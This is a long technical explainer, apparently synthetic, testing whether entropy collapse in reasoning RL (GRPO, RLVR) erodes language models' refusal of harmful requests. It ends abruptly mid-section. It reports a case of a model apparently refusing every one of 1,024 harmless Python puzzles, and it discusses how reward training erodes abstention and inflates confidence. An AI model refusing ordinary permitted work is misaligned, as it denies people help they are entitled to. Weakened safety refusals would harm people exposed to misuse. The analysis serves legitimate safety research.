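# Does entropy collapse in reasoning RL make language models refuse less?

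## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

Developers widely use reinforcement learning to make language models better at maths and code. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model's outputs also become much less random during training. Researchers call this entropy collapse when the drop in randomness is steep and early, and most of them worry about it because a model that keeps writing the same solution has stopped finding new ones.

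Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or with building a weapon. If training on maths suppresses a model's occasional behaviours, and the model refuses some harmful prompts only occasionally, then the training could make it more compliant with harmful requests, even though the training data contained none.

### How a model writes, and how RLVR changes it

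A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses, and one early draw can determine what kind of response follows. For example, drawing "can't" instead of "'d" after "I" can lead to a refusal. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action.

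Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains this policy on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as problems with a known numerical answer or code that must pass unit tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists RLVR as the newest of three methods that developers apply after pretraining. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions in a question-and-answer format, and preference fine-tuning then moves it towards responses that people prefer. Models learn to refuse mainly in these two stages, according to *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), so when RLVR follows them, it acts on refusal behaviour the model has already learned.

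The reward in RLVR is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including wrong answers, unfinished answers and "I don't know".

A common algorithm for turning these rewards into changes in the model is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). One step starts with a prompt, say a competition problem, to which the model writes a group of responses, say eight. The checker marks them, and each response gets a score called its advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

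$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of the eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, whether or not it was part of a good step. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the other six. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far at once. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

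GRPO scores only responses to the prompts in its training set. If one of the eight responses had declined to answer the maths problem, the update would have made that refusal less likely, along with the wrong answers. A refusal to explain how to launder money gets no score, because the training set contains no such request. Training can change how the model responds to that request only indirectly, through the weights the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

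### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a single next-token distribution it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over the tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If only four tokens can come next and each has probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 4 for the flat distribution and about 1.2 for the peaked one. In a hundred draws from the peaked distribution, the three unlikely tokens would appear about three times in total.

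Policy entropy averages this quantity over a lot of text. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, define it as

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{D}) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is the model's response. The formula gives the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in each response and then over the prompts.

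That average is taken over training prompts, so the entropy curve from a maths run describes the model's behaviour on maths. It is also taken over tokens, while refusing is a property of a whole response. If a model is split fifty-fifty between declining and helping at one early token of a 200-token reply, and certain about the other 199, its average entropy is 0.69 divided by 200, or about 0.003 nats. This measure would show almost complete collapse even though the model still refuses half the time.

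Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and entropy fell towards zero in all of them. On average, 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Base models have not been through the stages that teach refusal, so these runs are evidence only about entropy. In a more recent GRPO run, reported in *ReflectRL* (2026), entropy fell from 0.97 nats to below 0.03 by step 250. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes a run in which entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps and the model ended up producing about four tokens when it should have been writing multi-line code edits. A model with low entropy has settled on some kind of output, but not necessarily a good one.

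### Refusal, and the other thing people call refusal

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions spread evenly over 44 topics, classifies responses as refusal or fulfilment based on their content. A response counts as fulfilment if it contains substantial material that directly helps with the unsafe request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Any other response counts as a refusal, including one that begins "Sure, here is my response" and then provides nothing useful.

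*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses a method that takes less computation, matching the openings of responses against a list of stock refusal phrases. Phrase matching counts a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal, while the content rule counts it as fulfilment. Xie and colleagues collected more than 7,000 human judgements to compare automated judges, and found that a fine-tuned model of 7 billion parameters could agree with people over 80% of the time, about as well as much larger models. That is accurate enough to detect large effects, but a gap of a few points between two papers with different judges might mean very little.

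The refusal rate is the share of sampled responses that decline the request, averaged over prompts. With ten responses to each of the 440 instructions, a judge would classify 4,400 responses. A rate of 50% can describe a model that refuses every prompt about half the time, or one that always refuses half of the prompts and never refuses the other half. The hypothesis requires prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, because a response that never occurs cannot become less likely.

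Abstention on unanswerable questions is a different behaviour. The model declines because a fact is missing or because it does not know, and the right reply is something like "I don't know". Von Recum and colleagues describe the distinction as "cannot" against "should not". A model cannot correctly average five numbers if one is missing, whereas it could write a phishing email but should not because the developer's policy forbids it.

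Papers use "abstention" and "refusal" inconsistently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for both safety refusals and "I don't know" answers, and defines it as the refusal to answer a query. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) separates the two and recommends leaving safety refusals to safety benchmarks, because including them would confound capability scores. Other papers use "refusal rate" to mean the rate of "I don't know" answers. A reader who sees a claim that refusal collapses after reasoning training can therefore easily miss that the questions were maths problems with a number deleted.

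There is decent evidence that reasoning training hurts abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models do worse than their instruction-tuned counterparts at abstaining relative to answering. But a maths reward directly affects abstention, because "I don't know" earns zero on the training problems, whereas it doesn't directly affect the refusal of harmful requests. Below, "refusal" means refusing harmful requests unless stated otherwise.

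### The five premises

The full hypothesis is a chain of claims that uses the term "response mode", meaning a class of whole responses of the same kind, such as refusing or complying. A minority mode is a response mode that has less than half of the probability on a given prompt.

1. RLVR on maths and code sharply lowers policy entropy.
2. Lower entropy takes probability away from minority modes.
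3. On the harmful prompts in question, refusal is a minority mode.
4. The effect reaches untrained prompts, meaning prompts of a kind absent from the training data, and harmful requests in particular.
5. So refusal rates on harmful requests fall, and training that preserved entropy would prevent the fall.

The second premise describes sharpening, in which likely modes become more likely and unlikely ones become rarer, whatever they contain. Sharpening differs from selection, in which a mode becomes rarer because it receives less reward than other modes. Both can make a behaviour disappear, and they may look the same if we see only the model's outputs.

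Sharpening can make either refusal or compliance more likely, depending on which is already more common, so the hypothesis depends heavily on the third premise. If a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, sharpening would push that rate towards zero, but it would push a 90% refusal rate towards 100%, and maths training would then make the model safer on that prompt.

The last premise implies that refusal will fall along with entropy during RLVR, and that keeping entropy up will help preserve refusal. The first prediction could be true without the second, because refusal might fall for some reason unrelated to entropy. In that case, keeping entropy up would do nothing for safety. But if the fall in entropy is the cause, the several techniques that researchers have already built to keep entropy up and improve maths scores would also give developers some protection of refusal behaviour.

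### Where the idea appears in print

The closest published claim to this hypothesis is one sentence in a position paper, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that many reported gains from RLVR need better measurement, and that the gains come with side effects, which they call a "tax", such as fewer abstentions and more confident errors. After noting that refusal rates often collapse, they offer as "one hypothesis" that "sparse, verifiable rewards combined with entropy pressure tend to encourage determinacy under weak evidence". They do not define "entropy pressure", and the measurements they present with this sentence do not include entropy.

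It is also a suggestion about abstention. In the supporting table, DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, left 480 factual questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart with large-scale reinforcement learning, left 81. The results for the smaller models don't fit well with a cause specific to reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, a version with supervised fine-tuning on R1's written reasoning left 76, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Imitating long chains of reasoning was enough to remove nearly all of the abstentions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tax is not unique to RLVR.

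When they discuss harmful requests later in the same paper, they give a different explanation, which does not involve entropy: long, explicit reasoning gives attackers more to exploit. Their conjecture about lost abstention therefore has to be extended to cover lost safety refusals. They do recommend that evaluations track output entropy and refusal together with accuracy, and a test of the extension would need roughly those data.

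For the collapse in refusal rates, they cite *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025). Song and colleagues trained four models on competition maths and then gave them unanswerable questions. After training, Qwen2.5-7B said "I don't know" to about 1% of the questions on each of three test sets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 1% or fewer. Song and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because every problem in standard training has an answer and declining to answer never earns reward. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the rate on their own test set rose to 73% for Qwen2.5-7B and 75% for the Llama model, though it barely changed for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The drop in refusals looks like selection, and the remedy worked by changing which responses earned reward.

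The citation for the entropy conjecture is Li and Ng (2025), *The Hallucination Dilemma*, but that paper describes nearly the reverse of entropy collapse. Li and Ng try to explain why reasoning models make more things up. They argue that when correct answers are rare, a model has to keep sampling widely to find any, so training with a 0-or-1 reward must hold entropy *above* some minimum. In their view, this remaining randomness raises the risk of hallucination. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) interprets their argument the same way, as a claim that RL forces a model to maintain high entropy while it explores.

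Another of their results fits the word "determinacy" better. A model that gives one particular wrong answer with complete certainty earns zero reward on every sample, so the gradient is zero and training cannot change the model's answer. Wu and colleagues seem to have combined this result and the entropy argument in one sentence. But the same would be true of a model that always answered a problem with "I don't know" and always scored zero, so the result does not explain why training should replace abstention with confident answers. The benchmarks Li and Ng use to measure the problem test for false statements, and none of them contains a request that a model should refuse on safety grounds.

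## Why entropy falls during reasoning RL

There is good evidence that RLVR sharply lowers policy entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. Policy entropy fell from 0.366 nats to 0.118 with one model update per batch of responses, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. The effective number of next tokens fell from 1.44 to 1.13 with one update per batch and 1.02 with four.

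### The covariance result

The usual explanation comes from Cui and colleagues, who adapted a derivation by Jiacai Liu. It concerns a single next-token distribution, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) presents it in four steps.

Before drawing a token, the model computes a score $z_a$, called a logit, for every token $a$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

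Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. To a first approximation, the change in entropy is the sum of each logit's change times the slope of entropy in that logit:

$$\Delta H \approx \sum_a \frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a}\,\Delta z_a$$

The next step is to find the slope. Differentiating the entropy of a softmax distribution gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\big(\log \pi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\log \pi]\big)$$

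where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Raising the logit of a token with above-average log-probability lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a token with below-average log-probability increases it. Putting the slope into the sum produces a covariance:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big)$$

The third step works out how training moves the logits. A basic policy-gradient update pushes up each sampled token in proportion to its advantage $A(a)$. Averaged over the tokens that the model might sample, and with advantages that average to zero, the movement is $\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $\pi(a)$ appears because the model samples likely tokens more often. Substituting this movement gives the result:

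$$\Delta H \approx -\,\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Under natural policy gradient, a variant that removes the extra $\pi(a)$, entropy falls when log-probability and advantage covary positively.

For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats. If only the most likely token leads to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.7 and the advantages (here, reward minus average) are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.099 nats, and computing the new distribution directly gives a fall of 0.102. If only the least likely token leads to a correct answer, entropy rises by about 0.03 nats.

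So RLVR lowers entropy when the tokens the model already prefers also tend to earn reward, which is normal for a model with decent prior knowledge of maths. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout their training of Qwen2.5-7B. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is a better guide to correctness, and smaller on hard ones.

The derivation assumes a "tabular" policy, in which every context has its own logits and training adjusts them independently of other contexts' logits. It therefore leaves out the shared weights through which maths training could affect refusal.

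The covariance estimate is also a poor predictor of how entropy changes at individual training steps. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves over a run. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the estimate with measured entropy changes in three models and found correlations no higher than 0.05. Its own estimate, which takes more factors into account, reached about 0.4. Jin and colleagues also found only weak correlations. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter. Better evidence for the mechanism comes from experiments that remove some tokens from training and measure the effect on entropy.

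### Which tokens lower entropy

In Hao and colleagues' formula, a token in a context with entropy $H$ counts as likely if its probability is above $e^{-H}$. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it. The threshold rises as entropy falls, from 0.25 at 1.39 nats to about 0.84 at 0.17 nats, where even a token with a probability of 0.5 counts as unlikely.

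Sampling usually picks likely tokens, so positive advantages mostly strengthen tokens that were already likely, and negative advantages mostly weaken them. Jin and colleagues tested the effect on entropy by training on only part of the data, with four updates per batch. When they dropped the tokens with negative advantages, entropy ended at 0.015 nats, slightly lower than in the ordinary run. When they dropped the tokens with positive advantages, it ended at 0.884 nats, more than twice its starting level. Hao and colleagues ran the same comparison and saw the same pattern.

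In *UloRL*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) excluded from training only the tokens in correct answers that the model already gave a probability of at least 0.99. Entropy then rose during training in all three Qwen3 models they tested, whereas it fell when they trained on every token. Much of the collapse therefore seems to come from reinforcing tokens that the model was already almost certain to produce.

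Unlikely tokens in wrong answers also matter. Cui and colleagues calculated a covariance for each token at the first training step by multiplying the deviations of its log-probability and its advantage from their batch averages. The average over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. Likely tokens in correct answers can hardly reach such values. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it can be above the average by only about the policy entropy, which is below 1 nat in the runs above, and an advantage cannot exceed about 2.6 with eight responses per problem. The extreme values must therefore come mostly from very unlikely tokens in wrong answers, which training was making even less likely. When Cui and colleagues restrained the updates on the highest-covariance tokens, at most 0.2% of the total, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as in the baseline.

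This part of the collapse matters for the refusal hypothesis because it removes rare behaviour directly. But it acts on tokens the model sampled in wrong answers to maths problems, and those tokens lose probability because they received less reward than the alternatives.

### Clipping, repeated updates and narrow data

GRPO's clipping rule uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. By default, training stops pushing the token's probability up once the ratio passes 1.2, and stops pushing it down once the ratio drops below 0.8.

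The upper bound mainly limits rare tokens. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 on one batch before its gradient disappears, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach the bound, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a run and found that most involved low-probability tokens. The upper bound therefore blocks some of the updates that would raise entropy by rewarding rare tokens in correct answers. The lower bound instead slows the fall in entropy, because it limits how much probability a rare token in a wrong answer can lose on one batch.

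*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates these effects mathematically by considering random rewards. A random reward is unrelated to a token's probability, so the covariance is zero on average and clipping is the only systematic influence on entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out a similar gap in the theory. In that paper's setting, Cui and colleagues' formula implies constant entropy, but measured entropy changed with clipping.

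A technique called Clip-Higher raises the upper bound to 1.28, which gives rare rewarded tokens more room to grow. It comes from DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. Jin and colleagues compared it with four other settings, using four updates per batch:

| Setting | Limits on the ratio | Final entropy (nats) | Average maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.018 | 44.99 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 43.96 |
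| Clip-Lower | 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.90 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.22 |
| Clip-Free | none | 0.067 | 44.95 |

Entropy moved in the directions the theory predicts. Final entropy with Clip-Higher was 34 times as high as with Clip-Lower, but average accuracy was almost the same. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy at each run's best checkpoint and entropy at the end of training, so the two columns may describe slightly different models.

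Clipping makes the collapse worse, but it isn't the root cause. As Du and colleagues note, nothing gets clipped when the model learns only from responses produced by its current weights, because every ratio is then exactly 1. Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch met this condition, and entropy still fell by two thirds. Further updates on the same batch amplify the existing trend. They made entropy fall faster under the default bounds and rise faster under Clip-Higher.

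Clip-Higher does not control entropy precisely. Du and colleagues tried its upper clipping bound of 1.28 on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and saw what they call an entropy explosion. *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* reports that many policy-gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy, and that practical details such as numerical precision also significantly affect it.

Because the outcome depends so much on these settings, the first premise is true of ordinary GRPO but not of all RLVR. In Jin and colleagues' tests, entropy under DAPO ended at 0.479 nats, higher than at the start of training. If a model from such a run refused less afterwards, a collapse of policy entropy on maths could not be the reason.

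Narrow training data can also lower entropy, though the evidence is less clear. Jin and colleagues trained on subsets of the problems, chosen either at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. Final entropy stayed between 0.086 and 0.118 nats for every subset of 1,246 problems or more. With 616 problems, it dropped to 0.024 for the clustered subset and 0.029 for the random one. Clustered subsets usually gave lower entropy than random subsets of the same size, but the differences were small, and at 5,031 problems the random subset gave lower entropy. The model trained on 616 clustered problems scored 45.1% on maths, against 44.1% for the full set, so good accuracy doesn't show that entropy has stayed high.

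### Entropy, accuracy and confidence

Cui and colleagues also proposed a relation between policy entropy $\mathcal{H}$ and accuracy $R$ on held-out problems:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Since $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the effective number of next tokens, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards 1, reaching a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, then predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on maths and 1.2 on code. They concluded that models trade entropy for reward.

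The close fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the accuracy gain. In Cui and colleagues' runs, 76% of the gain came in the first 200 steps, along with most of the entropy loss. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will fit a smooth curve even if neither causes the other. Cui and colleagues also say that the relation may not be universal, and they found no relationship between entropy level and performance when they controlled entropy directly.

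To prevent a lasting fall in entropy, Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below a target, and they adjusted its strength during training. With the target set to the starting entropy of 0.366 nats, entropy dipped sharply, recovered and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition still rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for the same training without the bonus. A model can therefore learn to solve more problems without a lasting fall in entropy. However, on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model trained with the bonus scored 6.3%, compared with 12.4% for the one trained without it.

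*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found no stable link between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark. *What Broke & Why* also describes some low-entropy runs as productive and advises developers to check entropy alongside validation results.

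Low entropy went along with worse calibration, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Penalizing entropy made this effect worse, and rewarding entropy reduced it. The rise in probabilities is nearly the same finding as the fall in entropy, since a model with low entropy assigns high probability to almost everything it writes. The narrower gap is more informative, because it means the model's confidence rose more for incorrect responses than for correct ones.

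### Prompts outside maths

All of these entropy figures come from responses to maths problems. Hao and colleagues report that entropy on the training data is a good guide to entropy on unseen data such as test sets, but their benchmarks cover only maths and code.

Jin and colleagues also measured what they call prompt entropy, the model's uncertainty over the text of the prompt rather than its response. They divided it by its value before training and tracked this ratio through the run, on AIME 2024 problems and on prompts from IF-Eval, an instruction-following benchmark. The ratio fell and then levelled off on both, but it fell less on IF-Eval. They plot these ratios without giving numbers. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which, unlike the Qwen model, had already been instruction-tuned.

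So maths training changes next-token distributions on other kinds of text. But IF-Eval prompts are ordinary instructions, not harmful requests, and the model's uncertainty about a prompt's wording is weak evidence of whether it will comply. Even on maths, prompt entropy barely correlated with response accuracy.

Their benchmark scores show more directly how responses changed. After GRPO with four updates per batch, the Qwen model's average success rate on IF-Eval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 22.7% to 29.8%, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 64 responses succeeded fell from 80.5% to 70.4%. On some prompts, then, successes had become too rare to appear in 64 attempts, even though the training data contained only maths.

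Keeping entropy up on maths did not prevent this loss of rare successes on IF-Eval, a different kind of prompt. The share fell further, to 66.2%, with Clip-Higher, and to 62.1% in the run that dropped positive-advantage tokens and ended with an entropy of 0.884 nats. Each figure comes from a single run, and Jin and colleagues did not report the entropy of the IF-Eval responses.

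## When a rare kind of response loses probability

Policy entropy can be almost zero while a model still refuses half the time, as the earlier fifty-fifty example showed. So lower entropy does not always take probability away from less common kinds of response, as the second premise assumes.

### Token entropy and the choice between modes

The entropy of a whole response equals the expected sum of its token entropies. It also splits into two parts:

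$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{mode}) + H(\text{response}\mid\text{mode})$$

Here $H(\text{mode})$ is the uncertainty about which kind of response the model will give, and $H(\text{response}\mid\text{mode})$ is the uncertainty about the exact text once the kind is known.

A 500-token answer at 0.3 nats a token has about 150 nats of entropy. The choice between refusing and complying contributes at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than half a percent of that. A model could therefore go from refusing half the time to never refusing while its average entropy changed by only 0.0014 nats a token, too little to notice on an entropy curve.

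*Not All Entropy Is Equal* applies the same split to correct maths answers, where a mode is a solution strategy. Overall entropy can fall because the model has stopped making mistakes while keeping all its strategies, or because it has dropped some of them. High entropy doesn't guarantee a variety of valid strategies either. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can keep its token entropy high by varying locally plausible tokens that all lead to invalid reasoning.

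A model's token entropy can be very low while its final answers still vary widely. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports token entropy and the entropy of the final answers for a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. On one maths benchmark, token entropy was 0.087 and answer entropy was 1.64. On another, token entropy was lower, at 0.065, but answer entropy was higher, at 4.88.

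Token entropy follows the variety of a model's wording. Jin and colleagues compared it with n-gram diversity, a measure based on how many different short word sequences appear in the responses, and found an average rank correlation of 0.88 over four training runs with different entropy bonuses. But n-gram diversity would count two differently worded refusals as varied, so we can learn little from this result about how often a model refuses rather than complies. Measuring that requires many responses to each prompt. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) takes this approach for maths, sampling 32 responses per question and calculating token entropy and answer entropy separately.

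### A model with one logit per mode

The effect of training on whole modes is easier to see in a simplified model that ignores tokens. Each mode $i$ has a logit $z_i$, a probability $p_i$ given by the softmax of the logits, and a reward $r_i$. Training moves the logits in the direction that most quickly raises the average reward, $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$.

Each logit then follows the same rule as the token logits in the covariance derivation, changing in proportion to probability times advantage:

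$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this equation. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average update of Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, follows the direction given by the equation. With 0-or-1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of the movement on a single prompt but not its direction.

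Suppose a model solves a maths problem one way with probability 0.6, solves it another way with probability 0.3, and refuses to answer with probability 0.1. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a refusal earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9.

| Mode | Probability | Reward | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common solution | 0.6 | 1 | +0.06 | +0.0144 |
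| Rarer solution | 0.3 | 1 | +0.03 | −0.0018 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.0126 |

The refusal loses probability through selection, because it earns less reward than the alternatives, not because it is rare. If the model refused 60% of the time and refusing still earned no reward, the refusal's logit would fall even faster, at a rate of 0.24. Sharpening would instead raise the refusal's probability in that case, because refusal would be the majority response.

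Sharpening widens the gap between the two correct solutions. Both earn full reward on every attempt, but the model samples the common one twice as often, so its logit rises twice as fast and the rarer one loses probability.

Running the equations forward with both effects gives the two correct solutions probabilities of about 79% and 20% when the refusal has fallen to 1%, and about 91% and 9% when it has fallen to 0.1%. The refusal takes nearly nine times as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%, because a mode's logit moves more slowly as the mode becomes rarer.

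Sharpening in this model depends on some responses failing. If the refusal also received a reward of 1, the logits would not change, just as a group of all-correct responses provides no learning signal in GRPO.

Like the covariance derivation, the model ignores shared weights, so it describes only refusals on maths prompts. It also leaves out clipping, the optimiser and any KL penalty, a training term that discourages the language model from moving away from its starting distribution.

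### How often training meets a refusal

A chat model rarely refuses a maths problem. If it does so with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one refusal appears in a group of eight responses is

$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

At a probability of 0.1, the chance would be 57%. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a mode's logit also shrinks towards zero as the mode's probability does. In the example above, if the refusal's probability fell from 0.1 to 0.001 and the average reward stayed the same, the rate of change of its logit would go from −0.09 to −0.0009.

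So RLVR on maths rarely penalises refusals directly. At that rate, one pass over 17,000 problems with eight responses each would include about 136 refusals. If the other seven responses in the group were correct, the refusal would get an advantage of about −2.6, the strongest penalty GRPO can give in a group of that size.

Refusals of harmless technical prompts can also be much more common than one in a thousand. When d'Aliberti and colleagues gave Python puzzles to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the provider's metadata marked all 1,024 responses at the third difficulty level as refusals. Asking for the expression directly, without a system message, reduced the number to 3. The metadata doesn't show whether the model or a separate filter produced the refusals. If a model in training refused this often, selection would have many refusals to act on.

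### Why equally rewarded modes drift apart

Researchers disagree about what causes sharpening between modes that earn the same reward. The cause matters for the refusal hypothesis because it determines whether a KL penalty or an entropy bonus can protect a rare mode.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the objective itself as the cause. The paper states that, without an entropy bonus, any policy that maximises accuracy must put all its probability on one correct response. Its proof shows only that such a policy is among the best, because a policy that splits its probability 60–40 between two correct responses also has perfect accuracy.

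Their measurements don't depend on that proof. During GRPO training of Qwen3-8B, average confidence on AIME 2024 problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence that counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Training therefore concentrated the model's responses, but the objective alone doesn't explain why.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a 0-or-1 reward leaves infinitely many policies tied for best. A KL penalty breaks the tie. If $a(y)$ is the starting model's probability for response $y$, $v(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

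$$p_\beta(y) \propto a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

The exact optimum multiplies the probabilities of two responses with the same reward by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. With $\beta$ at about 0.42, the refusal in the example above would end at 1% and the two correct solutions at 66% and 33%, which is still 2 to 1.

Ordinary gradient training follows a different path because of the factor $p_i$ in the logit equation. The expected-reward objective gives the same value to every split of probability between equally good modes, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they also blame the objective, which weights each reward by the probability of its outcome, and call collapse unavoidable. d'Aliberti and colleagues, who use the same equation, attribute collapse to the training dynamics instead. The natural policy gradient supports their explanation because it maximises the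 same objective but removes the factor $p_i$. The logits of the two correct solutions would then both rise at 0.1, and the ratio of their probabilities would not change.

A real model may also be unable to represent the optimum that the KL penalty defines. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the 9 whose first and last tokens match are valid. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot reliably match the first token while keeping the original variety.

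With a moderate penalty ($\beta$ = 0.2), this model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the sequences it could get right by copying the previous token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Six other valid sequences, which hold about 49% of the probability in the ideal solution, had almost no probability left. A more capable model that could represent the ideal solution still collapsed under a weak penalty when training started from the original model. Starting from a solution found with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so the outcome also depends on the path training takes.

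*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, for any fixed KL penalty, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough. This is selection, because it requires unequal rewards. The theorem is relevant to a refusal that competes with correct maths answers, but it gives no reason to expect a KL penalty to fail when two modes earn the same reward.

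For the refusal hypothesis, this means that sharpening does occur, but it depends on the algorithm, the model's capacity and the training path. It starts only if some responses to the same prompt receive different rewards.

### Correcting for how often a mode appears

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Rare successes then count for more, and the logits change at a different rate:

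$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$$

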